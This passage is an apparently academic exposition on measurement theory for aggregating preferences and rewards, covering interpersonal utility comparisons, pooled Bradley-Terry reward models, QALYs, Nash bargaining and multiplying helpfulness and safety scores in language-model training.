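Utility has only an interval scale, so dividing user 2's numbers by 4 is admissible, but the sum then favours b. To choose between the two sums, we would need to know whether user 2 gains more from having a instead of b than user 1 loses. We can't get this interpersonal comparison from either user's preferences.

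### What each kind of comparison permits

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen generalized the problem by studying social welfare functionals, which are rules that take everyone's utilities for every option and return a ranking of the options for the group. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) connects these rules to measurement theory. Two sets of utilities are equivalent if they support the same meaningful statements, and a rule must give equivalent sets the same ranking. An assumption about comparability therefore specifies which transformations of the utilities may differ from person to person and which must be the same for everyone.

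| What is comparable between people | Admissible changes to a person's utility u | Rules that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | au + b, with a and b chosen separately for each person | Follow one person's utility |
| Gains and losses | au + b, with a common to all and b separate | Sum |
| Levels | Any strictly increasing function, common to all | Utility of the worst-off person, or of the person at another fixed rank |
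| Levels, gains and losses | au + b, with a and b common to all | Sum, worst-off person |
| The same, with a fixed zero | au, with a common to all | Also sums of powers, such as square roots of positive utilities |
| The same, with a fixed unit but no fixed zero | u + b, with b common to all | Also minus the sum of e⁻ᵘ |

The first row leads to a famous impossibility result. Suppose three people rank three options a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so the majority preferences form a circle, called a Condorcet cycle. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options, no rule based on rankings can simultaneously give a consistent ranking for every combination of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options using only people's preferences between those two, and avoid making one person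 a dictator.

Sen showed that replacing rankings with interval-scale utilities doesn't help if people's scales are separate. This is because, as with judges who have separate interval scales, a rule that compares two options using only those options' utilities can take account of who prefers which, but not how strongly. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) reports that the only continuous rules that also respect unanimous preferences follow one person's preferences, so no such rule treats everyone alike.

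A common unit for everyone's utilities is enough to make comparing options by their sums meaningful. If we multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number a and add a separate constant for each person, every option's sum is multiplied by a and shifted by the same total, so the ranking of the options stays the same. Judging an option by its worst-off person instead requires utility levels that are comparable between people, just as judging an answer by its weakest attribute required levels that were comparable between attributes.

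Blackorby and Bossert report that, for groups of at least three, if we can compare people's levels, gains and losses, the sum is the only continuous rule that treats everyone alike, counts any gain that harms nobody as an improvement, and ignores people whom the choice doesn't affect. If we can compare only levels, and we replace continuity with a mild condition against favouring inequality, the only rule that qualifies is leximin, which looks at the worst-off person and breaks ties by the next worst-off. So the choice between maximizing the total and protecting the worst-off depends partly on which comparisons we think we can make.

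### Populations of different sizes

A common unit is enough to compare totals only if every option affects the same people. Two people with utilities of 5 each have a total of 10, and three people with utilities of 3 each have a total of 9. If we add 2 to everyone's utility, the totals become 14 and 15, so the larger group now has the higher total. As with episodes that have different numbers of steps, comparing these totals requires a zero that is common to everyone and not arbitrary. For whole lives, that zero would have to be the level at which adding a person makes the total neither better nor worse.

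The averages are 5 and 3 before the change and 7 and 5 after it. Their order stays the same, so comparing averages requires comparable levels but no special zero. However, adding someone whose life is good but below average lowers the average, so it counts as a loss.

A developer faces this problem when one version of a product would serve more people than another but serve each less well. A natural choice of zero is the value of not using the product. *The Sign Estimator*, for example, assumes an "outside option" with a utility of 0 for everyone. But giving everyone the same number doesn't show that going without the product is equally good for everyone. Someone with a doctor nearby loses less by going without a medical chatbot than someone who has no other source of advice.

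### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used preferences over gambles to argue for adding people's utilities. Suppose each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and so do the preferences we adopt for the group. Suppose also that whenever every person is indifferent between two gambles, the group is indifferent too. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant.

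We can see why with two people and four outcomes:

- s gives both people a utility of 0
- p gives 1 to the first person and 0 to the second
- q gives 0 to the first person and 1 to the second
- r gives 1 to both

A fair coin between p and q gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, and so does a fair coin between r and s. Both people are indifferent between the two gambles, so the group must be as well. If V is the group's utility and we set V(s) to 0, it follows that V(r) = V(p) + V(q). The value to the group of both gains together is the sum of their separate values, and V(p) and V(q) are the two people's weights. (The weights are positive if we also require the group to prefer whatever benefits one person and harms nobody.)

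The theorem doesn't determine the weights. For our two users, weights of 1 and 1 rank a first and weights of 1 and ¼ rank b first, and both satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. Dividing user 2's utilities by 4 has the same effect as dividing that user's weight by 4, so "equal weights" has no meaning until we have a common unit for their utilities. *The Sign Estimator* adds the condition that the group's preferences treat everyone symmetrically, and gets an unweighted sum. But symmetry here means that swapping two people's utilities doesn't change the group's preferences, which assumes we already know which of their gains are equal.

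Sen raised a different objection in the 1970s, which John Weymark later developed. It concerns whether the quantities in the sum measure how well off people are. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility also reflects how people handle risk, so it may not measure well-being. Suppose we could measure well-being independently, and everyone's utility turned out to be its square root because people are cautious about risking it:

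| | Person 1's well-being | Person 2's well-being | Total well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Option 2 | 36 | 36 | 72 | 12 |

The sum in Harsanyi's theorem favours option 2, but a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible would choose option 1. On this view, the theorem shows only that we can write the group's preferences as a sum. Calling that sum total welfare requires a further argument.

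Harsanyi's defenders can reply that preferences among gambles are the best evidence we have of how much things matter to people, or that well-being has no other measure. Who is right depends on whether differences in well-being have sizes independent of the risks people would take for them. If they do, utilities can misstate those sizes. Otherwise, Sen and Weymark's example doesn't describe anything real, but the weights are still undetermined.

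The theorem gives even less support to adding scores learned from ordinary comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* cites it as a reason to aim for the population's average utility, but acknowledges that its own utilities are for outcomes that are certain, not for gambles. The unit of these utilities comes from how consistently people choose, which is not part of Harsanyi's conditions.

### Ways to supply a common unit

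One proposal, relative utilitarianism, rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. This treats the move from worst to best as equally important for everyone, so someone who barely cares which option wins counts as much as someone whose livelihood is at stake.

With only two options, equal ranges amount to a vote. In our example, each user gives 1 to their favourite and 0 to the other, so a and b tie. We now add an option c, with a utility of −3 for user 1 and 1 for user 2. Neither user prefers c to a or b, but it increases user 1's range to 4. After rescaling, a and b are only 0.25 apart for user 1 and still 1 apart for user 2, so the totals become 1.75 for a and 1 for b. Equal ranges escape Arrow's theorem because they allow the ranking of two options to depend on other options, as the ranking of a and b depends on c here.

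Another proposal is to give everyone's utilities the same variance, much as Whitfill and Slocum did with their labelers' offers, so that a typical difference counts equally for everyone. The two proposals can disagree:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total with equal ranges | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total with equal variances | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2 | 0 |

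Both users have a range of 10, so equalizing the ranges doesn't change their relative weights, and b wins. User 1 strongly prefers a and gives the other three options nearly equal scores, which makes that user's standard deviation smaller (4.2 compared with 5). Equalizing the variances therefore gives user 1 more weight, and a wins. In general, equalizing variances favours people with one strong preference over people who divide the options into two equal groups.

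Developers could instead assume that one chosen improvement, or a dollar, is worth the same to everyone. A dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so adding up what people would pay favours the rich. d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that the numbers could record each person's access to basic goods or opportunities instead of utilities. These are easier to compare between people, but somebody still has to decide that they are what matters. d'Aspremont and Gevers also accept that fully rational observers can disagree completely about how to make people's utilities comparable, and that the theory can't resolve the disagreement.

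### What a pooled score represents

*The Sign Estimator* uses an example to show that when developers fit a single Bradley-Terry score to many people's comparisons, the score can favor the response with the lower average value. Suppose 70% of people slightly prefer response A to response B, with a score gap of 1, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a gap of 3. The average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so B has the higher average. But people in the majority pick A 73% of the time and people in the minority pick it 5% of the time. Together they pick A 52.6% of the time, so the pooled score is 0.10 higher for A.

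If everyone preferred A by 0.10, the data would look the same, so we can't even tell from anonymous comparisons which response has the higher average. If the minority's gap were 100 instead of 3, the average would fall to −29.3, but annotators would still pick A 51% of the time, because no one can pick B more than 100% of the time, however much they care. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that without information about who made each comparison, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward. Their result covers every model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with reward.

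With more than two responses, the pooled scores rank each one by its Borda count, which is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative from the dataset. This holds both for reward models and for DPO. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user:

| | Type 1's reward | Type 2's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
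| Response B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Response C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

B has the highest average, and annotators pick it over A 50.2% of the time. But they pick A over C 57% of the time, and B over C only 52%. If A and B make up equal shares of the sampled alternatives, B has the higher Borda count when C makes up 2% of the sample, but A has the higher count when C makes up 4%. So even with unlimited data, the winner depends on how often the developer samples each alternative.

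To see how often this matters, the researchers estimated rewards for the answers to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 questions, about 20%, some change in the mix of alternatives would alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it would alter the top answer. In half of the affected questions, shifting about 23% of the sampling probability was enough. This is a large shift for a carefully balanced dataset, but few developers consider this kind of balance when choosing responses.

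Shirali and colleagues argue that developers should aim for the average reward across user types. Each type's choices depend only on differences between rewards, so each type's reward scale has its own zero. They prove that, under mild conditions, any formula whose ranking doesn't depend on these zeros must be a weighted sum plus a constant. This excludes judging a response by the type that likes it least and using the Nash product, which multiplies people's gains.

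In Sen's framework, this argument requires gains and losses to be comparable across people. The common unit for comparing them comes from assuming that the same formula turns reward gaps into choice probabilities for every type of person. Suppose two types care equally about a medical error, but one reads the answers more carefully and so chooses more consistently. The careful type's estimated reward gaps will be larger, and an average with equal weights will favour that type. Equal weights treat people equally only if those who choose equally consistently also have the same amount at stake.

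### Learning the average with more information

If developers know each annotator's type, they can learn a separate reward for each type and average them. Shirali and colleagues also found a way to train the language model directly, as DPO does, when every type has judged every pair. It uses only unanimous judgments. If one type prefers A by 1 and another prefers B by 3, they agree on A 3.5% of the time and on B 25.6% of the time. The ratio of these is e⁻², and −2 is the sum of the two gaps, 1 and −3. In general, the odds that a unanimous choice goes to A are the product of the types' separate odds, so their logarithm is the sum of the gaps.

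In this example, the method discards the 71% of cases in which the types disagree. Surprisingly, with more than three types, any training loss of the general kind considered must ignore every disagreement to find the best policy.

They tested the method with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The reward model's ranking matched the average reward in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for standard training. When they trained the language model directly, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. But they kept drawing new judgments for each pair until all three types agreed. Doing this with real annotators would be expensive, and people who remember their last answer may just repeat it.

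The sign estimator uses no information about annotators but relies on an assumption about how they differ. It replaces the usual training loss with a count of the comparisons that the scores put in the wrong order, so minimizing the loss favors scores that agree with the majority on each pair. *The Sign Estimator* proves that this recovers the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that opposite deviations are equally common. Under this assumption, annotators pick each of two responses half the time if the responses have the same average utility. Raising one response's average makes people more likely to pick it, so the majority always chooses the response with the higher average.

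Standard training can fail even when this symmetry holds. Under certain assumptions about the data, it gives the least weight to the people with the clearest preferences, because it weights each person by the variance of their choices. This variance is p(1 − p), averaged over comparisons, where p is the probability that the person picks a given one of the two responses. For a single comparison, it is 0.25 for someone who picks each response half the time, but less than 0.05 for someone who picks one of them 95% of the time.

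To test the estimator, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini play 200 people, based on summaries of their answers to a long survey, and judge 43,834 pairs of responses. They fitted a list of numerical weights to each simulated person's choices and treated the average of these lists as the truth. The angle between the learned weights and the true average was 63° with standard training and 41° with the sign estimator. The learned ranking disagreed with the true one on 11.6% of pairs with standard training and 8.2% with the sign estimator. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between people, these shares rose to 18.2% and 11.2%. The sign estimator also did better than a method that used annotators' identities to sort them into groups.

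These results don't depend on exact symmetry, since the simulated people didn't satisfy it. But one language model played everyone, which makes it more plausible than usual that equally consistent choices mean the same thing for different people. The estimator also can't solve the problem of the strong minority. In the example with 70% and 30%, most choices favour A, so the estimator ranks A first as well. Although the method looks only at which response wins, its assumption of symmetry still relies on interpersonal comparisons, because differences that were symmetric may no longer be if we rescale some people's utilities.

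### Using only the order

Developers could stop comparing strengths of preference and require only that the combined ranking respect people's individual rankings. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach and tests reward learning against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a permitted reward function can produce it, reward learning produces that ranking.

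They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, much like the last layer of a typical reward model. They prove that the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide class of similar losses can then violate both axioms. In the proof, everyone prefers a response c' to a nearly identical response c, which has slightly more of the first feature and slightly less of the second. But larger differences among the other responses lead the fitted model to reward the first feature, so it scores c higher. Without the restriction to weighted sums, the pooled scores follow the Borda count, which satisfies Pareto optimality. A developer who can also adjust the features during training may therefore avoid this failure.

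Ge and colleagues design a rule, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, that satisfies both axioms. Copeland's method scores an option by how many others it beats in majority votes. The rule needs no common unit because it doesn't measure how much anyone cares. For the same reason, a minority with a great deal at stake can't outweigh a nearly indifferent majority. Pairwise majority consistency even forbids this whenever the majority's ranking is available.

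Majority preferences can also form a Condorcet cycle, which no single score can reproduce. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies how this depends on the representation, meaning the features a reward model uses to tell responses apart. It splits the model's excess loss, which is how far the model falls short of perfect predictions, into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as identical, and the other from preferences that no set of scores can fit.

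Suppose annotators pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. A perfect fit would need a gap of ln 2 in favour of the winner of each pair. But for any set of scores, the gaps from A to B to C and back to A must add up to 0, and these add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. If the representation can't distinguish A from C, the model must give them the same score, which hides part of the cycle.

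In experiments with synthetic data, ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, Dong and colleagues found that richer representations reduced the first kind of loss and increased the second. The total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. This is weaker evidence for coarse representations than it seems, because the best possible fit can't get worse when a finer representation keeps every distinction in the coarser one. The model can still give equal scores to responses that the coarser one confuses. In the example, the best fit scores A, B and C equally with either representation, and the total loss is the same. When the total rises, the cause must be something else, such as imperfect fitting.

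The cycle comes from averaging choice probabilities, which gives each annotator one vote on each pair. Suppose responses A, B and C have utilities of 20, 10 and 0 for the first annotator, 0, 20 and 10 for the second, and 10, 0 and 20 for the third. Their pooled choices form almost exactly the cycle above. If their utilities share a unit, all three responses have an average utility of 10, so they tie. Average utilities can never form a cycle, but without a common unit their order is arbitrary.

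## Multiplying value quantities

Designers sometimes multiply scores instead of adding them so that strength in one respect can't make up for total failure in another. If an answer's score is its helpfulness times its safety, a safety score of 0 makes the total 0, however helpful the answer is. But a product is meaningful only if the zeros of the quantities being multiplied aren't arbitrary, and for most value quantities they are.

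### Products and arbitrary zeros

Suppose two judges share an interval scale. They give one answer scores of 1 and 9, and another answer scores of 4 and 4.

| | First answer | Second answer | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 9 | 16 | Second |
| Product after adding 10 to every score | 209 | 196 | First |
| Sum | 10 | 8 | First |
| Sum after adding 10 to every score | 30 | 28 | First |

A little algebra shows why the products change order:

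(x + b)(y + b) = xy + b(x + y) + b²

Moving the zero by b adds b times the sum of the scores, plus the constant b², to their product, so the larger b is, the more closely the ranking by products follows the ranking by sums. If the two scales are separate, their zeros can move by different amounts, b and c, and the product becomes xy + cx + by + bc. Someone could then give either score as much weight as they liked by choosing the zeros.

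Negative numbers cause a different problem. Scores of −3 and −4 have the same product as 3 and 4, so two bad scores combine into a good one. If only one score is negative, improving the other makes the product worse. For example, −3 × 4 is −12, but −3 × 5 is −15.

A ranking by products is therefore meaningful when the inputs are positive and their zeros are not arbitrary. The unit of each input can be chosen arbitrarily and independently of the others, as we saw with products of powers.

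Even when a product fits someone's ranking, the ranking alone doesn't show that the values combine by multiplication. Luce and Narens (1983) point out in *Symmetry, Scale Types, and Generalizations of Classical Physical Measurement* that physicists could replace a product such as mass times velocity with the sum of the two logarithms, which gives the same order. To tell multiplication from addition, we need other evidence, such as a level of one attribute at which the other stops mattering, or choices among gambles.

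### Probability times utility

Expected utility multiplies each possible outcome's probability by its utility and adds up the products. The zero of utility is arbitrary, but moving it doesn't change how gambles rank, because the probabilities in each gamble total 1. Adding b to every utility therefore adds b to the expected utility of every gamble.

Adding a constant to every utility can change how options rank if we compare only one product from each expected-utility sum. Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of achieving something worth 10, plan B has a 90% chance of achieving something worth 4, and failure is worth 0. The expected utilities are 5 and 3.6. If we add 10 to every utility, the products for success become 10 and 12.6, which puts B ahead. But failure is now worth 10 too, which adds 5 to A's total and 1 to B's. The totals are 15 and 13.6, so A is still ahead by 1.4. Anyone who ranks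 projects by "chance of success times value of success" assumes that failure is worth 0 for every project, which is wrong if one project does damage when it fails.

### Years of life and their quality

Health economists often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). They multiply the number of years a patient will live by a weight for the patient's health, which is 1 for full health and 0 for death. Ten years at a weight of 0.6 make 6 QALYs, and seven years at 0.9 make 6.3. Adding 0.5 to both weights would change the totals to 11 and 9.8, reversing their order.

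This change isn't admissible, because it raises the weights for living patients but leaves death at 0. If we also raise the weight of death to 0.5 and count the same ten years for both patients, the second patient gets 7 × 1.4 for the years alive and 3 × 0.5 for the years after death, or 11.3 in total. That is 0.3 more than the first patient's 11, the same gap as before. Setting death at 0 lets us ignore the years after it, just as a reward of 0 lets us ignore the steps after an episode ends.

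Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, show which preferences justify the formula. They consider someone who will live for T years in a constant state of health Q and then die, and whose preferences among gambles over such lives satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Two more conditions are then both necessary and sufficient:

- **Risk neutrality:** in any state of health, the person is indifferent between a gamble over years of life and its average number of years for certain.
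- **The zero-condition:** if the number of years is 0, the state of health makes no difference.

The proof starts from risk neutrality, which means that within each state of health, utility is linear in T, so U(Q, T) = C(Q) + V(Q)T. Under the zero-condition, the lines for all states must meet at T = 0, so C(Q) is the same number for every Q. The zero of utility is arbitrary, so we can subtract that number, which leaves U(Q, T) = V(Q)T. Utility still has only an interval scale, but we have fixed its zero by assigning 0 to a life of no further years.

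In *The Zero-Condition*, Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues (1998) argue that nobody could violate the zero-condition, since zero years in good health and zero years in bad health are the same. The case for QALYs therefore depends on risk neutrality. A risk-neutral person would be indifferent between ten more years for certain and an even chance of twenty years or immediate death. Bleichrodt and colleagues report that people generally aren't risk-neutral about years of life, and conclude that QALYs are at best an approximation.

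Miyamoto and colleagues also prove a version that allows for caution. It replaces T with W(T), a function with W(0) = 0 that can give later years less value. In place of risk neutrality, it requires the person to accept the same odds in every state of health. If five years for certain are as good as a 60% chance of twelve years and a 40% chance of one, this must be true in good health and in bad. (States exactly as bad as death are an exception, because no number of years in them makes any difference.)

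Even this weaker condition can fail. One patient told the researchers that his health was almost intolerable but he wanted to live at least five more years to see his son graduate from high school. If extra years would be good for him up to the graduation and bad after it, no single function W could describe his preferences both in that state and in good health.

Researchers often find the weights with a method called time trade-off. *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L* explains that they ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in some other state. If the answer is six, the weight is 0.6. This calculation assumes every year counts equally. The method fails for a state that someone considers worse than death, because even zero years in full health would be better. Researchers use a different task for such states.

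States worse than death get negative weights, and multiplying by a negative number is correct here because twice as long in such a state is twice as bad. The calculation never multiplies two negative numbers, since nobody can live for a negative number of years.

Gambles also show that a sum would be the wrong formula. Miyamoto and colleagues compare two gambles. The first gives an even chance of one year in poor health or 25 years in excellent health. The second gives an even chance of one year in excellent health or 25 years in poor health. Each length of life and each state of health has a probability of one half in both gambles, so if utility were a score for years plus a score for health, the gambles would be equally good. But people would prefer the first. If poor health has a weight of 0.5, the first gamble has 12.75 expected QALYs and the second has 6.75.

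All of this concerns one person's preferences. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, an overview of the method, treats adding QALYs across people as a further value judgment that the axioms for one person don't settle.

### Gains over a disagreement point

Multiplication can also combine the utilities of different people without a common unit. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for bargaining problems. Each person's gain is the difference between their utility for an agreement and their utility for the disagreement point, which is what happens if nobody agrees. The solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains. Suppose two users have these utilities:

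| | User 1 | User 2 | Product of utilities | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 10 | 2 | | |
| Option a | 20 | 5 | 100 | 30 |
| Option b | 14 | 8 | 112 | 24 |

If we halve user 1's utilities and add 100, user 1's gains become 5 from a and 2 from b. If we also multiply user 2's utilities by 10, user 2's gains become 30 and 60. The products of the gains are 150 for a and 120 for b, so a still leads by a ratio of 5 to 4. The ratio stays the same because subtracting the disagreement utility removes each person's arbitrary zero, and changing a person's unit multiplies all the products by the same factor.

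We saw earlier that when people's interval scales are separate, a meaningful ranking has to follow one person's preferences. That result covers formulas that use only the utilities of the options being compared, so it doesn't apply to Nash's formula, which also uses the utilities of a third outcome.

The choice of disagreement outcome can change which option wins. If disagreement were worth 4 to user 2 instead of 2, the products of gains would be 10 and 16, and b would win. People who can do well without an agreement therefore get more from one. A developer who combines users' preferences this way must decide whether disagreement means keeping the current model, having no model or something else. Before multiplying the gains, the developer must also exclude options that leave anyone worse off than disagreement, since two losses have a positive product.

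### Attributes that interact

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* describes a utility function that includes a product but doesn't need natural zeros. Let u₁ and u₂ be utilities for an answer's accuracy and clarity, each running from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. Suppose that someone's preferences among gambles over accuracy don't depend on the level of clarity, and vice versa. Their utility for the whole answer then has the form

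U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₁u₂

where the three constants add up to 1. If k₃ is 0, the formula is a sum. Otherwise we can rewrite it as a product of two factors minus a constant, so Keeney and Raiffa call it multiplicative:

U = (k₃u₁ + k₂)(k₃u₂ + k₁)/k₃ − k₁k₂/k₃

We can find the constants by asking the person about gambles. Consider a gamble with a 40% chance of an answer that is best in both accuracy and clarity, and a 60% chance of one that is worst in both. If the person is indifferent between this gamble and an answer sure to have the best accuracy and the worst clarity, k₁ is 0.4. Suppose that k₂ and k₃ are both 0.3.

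These constants absorb the arbitrary zeros. If we add 10 to every accuracy utility and call the result v, we can write the same U as

U = 0.4v − 2.7u₂ + 0.3vu₂ − 4

The weight on clarity has changed from 0.3 to −2.7 to offset the new zero, so every answer keeps the same utility. A bare product has no separate terms for accuracy and clarity, so it has no weight that can change to offset a new zero.

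The formula reduces to a bare product only if k₁ and k₂ are both 0, which means that at the worst level of either attribute, the other doesn't matter. Miyamoto and colleagues prove a more general result. Applied to an assistant, it gives a developer two questions to ask before multiplying safety by helpfulness:

- Is there a level of safety so low that helpfulness makes no difference?
- Would the developer accept the same odds in a gamble over safety at every level of helpfulness (except one at which safety makes no difference)?

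If both answers are yes, the developer's utility is a safety score times a helpfulness score. If not, the developer needs a formula with more terms.

### Likelihood times severity

Risk assessors often rate the likelihood and the severity of a possible harm from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A harm with likelihood 2 and severity 5 scores 10, and one with likelihood 3 and severity 4 scores 12, so the second looks more urgent. But if the ratings show only an order, we could just as well rate the top level of severity 10 instead of 5, and then the first harm would score 20 and look more urgent.

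Some organizations define each level as about ten times the one below, so that a likelihood of 3 might mean 1% a year and a likelihood of 4 might mean 10%. The labels are then logarithms, and the assessor should add them. If one harm is rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and another is rated 2 and 3, the sums are 6 and 5, so the first harm has about ten times the expected loss. Multiplying the labels instead gives 5 and 6, which wrongly ranks the second harm higher.

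Multiplying likelihood by severity is correct if likelihood is a probability and severity is the loss compared with no harm, because the product is then the expected loss. Without such numbers, assessors can fill in a table with a priority for each combination of likelihood and severity levels. Renumbering the levels doesn't change the priorities, but someone has to choose and defend each one.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had a model use written rules of this kind to sort an AI system's unsafe responses into four levels of harm. "Low", for example, covers moderately severe harm that is unlikely to happen, and "high" covers any harm of high severity. Among unsafe responses to prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking were at the top two levels, compared with 42.7% for o3, an earlier model. These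 are proportions of responses, so the comparison doesn't depend on the numbers assigned to the levels.

### Helpfulness times safety

The same research team did multiply two scores in training. For each response to a safety-related prompt, one model scores its safety, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is h × s. A response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and borderline cases fall in between. The helpfulness score counts indirect help, such as suggesting a safe alternative, as well as direct answers.

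The zero for safety ensures that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation. The zero for helpfulness is harder to justify, because a completely useless response gets a reward of 0 whether it is safe or dangerous. Giving credit for indirect help reduces this problem, since a refusal that includes an explanation and alternatives scores above 0.

Where the helpfulness scale has its zero also affects ordinary cases. Suppose a borderline response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, while a cautious one scores 0.4 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0.45 and 0.40, so training favours the borderline response. If we give a useless response 0.2 instead of 0, and rescale the other helpfulness scores linearly to fit between 0.2 and 1, the rewards become 0.46 and 0.52, and training favours the cautious response. A scale that runs from 0 to 1 doesn't necessarily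 have a natural zero.

Keeney and Raiffa's formula shows what the adjustment means. The new reward, s(0.2 + 0.8h), equals 0.2s + 0.8hs, so it gives some credit for safety alone. If rewards represent the developer's preferences, the 0.2 means that the developer is indifferent between a safe but useless response and a gamble with a 20% chance of a perfect response and an 80% chance of a severe violation. With the bare product, the developer would be indifferent between the useless response and a certain severe violation. Few developers would agree to that, so developers should consider such gambles before choosing a scale's zero.

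Yuan and colleagues compared models trained with this reward with models trained to refuse unsafe requests. In a controlled experiment, human reviewers judged 90% of responses safe with the new method and 87% with the old one. The new model's response was more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the old model's in 30%. This is good evidence for the method as a whole. It doesn't show that a product is better than a sum, because the baseline used neither and the researchers also changed the training examples used before reinforcement learning.

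### Combining chances of success

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give multiplication a firmer basis by turning scores into probabilities. They start with a separate Bradley-Terry reward model for each property, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. For each prompt and property, they choose a reference level r_ref, usually based on the score of some reference response. A response counts as good on a property if a judge would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with score r is good with probability p = σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the sigmoid function. The transformed reward is ln p, so adding the transformed rewards for several properties gives the logarithm of the product of the probabilities. If the judgments are independent for any given response, this product is the probability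 that the response is good on every property.

Here are two responses with different strengths:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating the helpfulness reference | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance of beating the harmlessness reference | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Sum of log-odds | 0.81 | 0 |

The log-odds are the original score gaps, r − r_ref, so adding the two reward models' scores gives A the higher total. Suppose a language model is equally likely to produce either response at first, and a developer trains it with a KL penalty of weight 1. The best policy makes A 2.25 times as likely as B if the developer uses the original scores, but makes B about 1.4 times as likely as A if the developer uses the transformed ones.

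The transformation also reduces the incentive to improve responses that are already good. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a response about ten times as likely under the original reward, but only about 1% more likely under the transformed one.

The reference level supplies the missing zero, because subtracting it removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Wang and colleagues call a fixed reference that ignores the prompt "fundamentally not meaningful". When they used 0 for every prompt, the results were worse than with no transformation. When training for harmlessness alone, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they used an estimate of the score that 85% of the model's earlier responses to the prompt would fall below.

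The reference levels also set the balance between properties, much as weights do in a sum. If we raise the helpfulness reference by 2 in the example, the chances of beating it fall to 0.55 for A and 0.12 for B. The products become 0.11 and 0.06, which puts A ahead. Developers therefore need a reason for their reference levels, such as a standard they want every answer to meet.

The scores must also be in log-odds. If both reward models' score gaps were a tenth of the correct size, A's chances would appear to be 0.55 and 0.47, with a product of 0.258. B's would stay at 0.5 and 0.5, with a product of 0.25, so A would again come out ahead. The score gaps of ArmoRM and Skywork clearly aren't both in log-odds, so reward models like these would need calibration before multiplying.

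In experiments, Wang and colleagues compared their method with weighted sums of the original scores, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9. They counted a response as a success if it was both more helpful and more harmless than the model's typical earlier response. Their method produced more successes than the weighted sums for a given amount of change to the model. This definition of success suits a method designed to make responses good in both ways. A developer who would accept a slightly less helpful response that was much more harmless, or the reverse, might still prefer a weighted sum.

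### Gates and multipliers in recent systems

Multiplication is easiest to justify when one factor is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiply correctness by a second model's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the response. Both factors are on absolute scales. A correct bug fix gets a higher reward if it looks like a human programmer's work, but an incorrect one always gets 0.

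Damani and colleagues warn against using a second factor that can be negative. If we replaced the probability with its logarithm, a correct response with a probability of 0.3 would score −1.2, below the 0 for an incorrect response, so training could discourage correct answers. Training with the probability itself raised accuracy at fixing programs from 50% to 65% and kept the repairs about as small as human ones. Training on correctness alone also improved accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs.

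*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports a similar problem in training a robot. Its reward function multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks when the robot violates a constraint. If the reward includes a penalty of −4 for jerky movement, a violation that lowers the factor to 0.5 reduces that penalty to −2. The paper solves this by replacing every penalty with a positive reward for good behaviour.

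In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) use multiplication to stop language models from writing too much. They multiply the reward for a response by

1 / (1 + α × length / average length)

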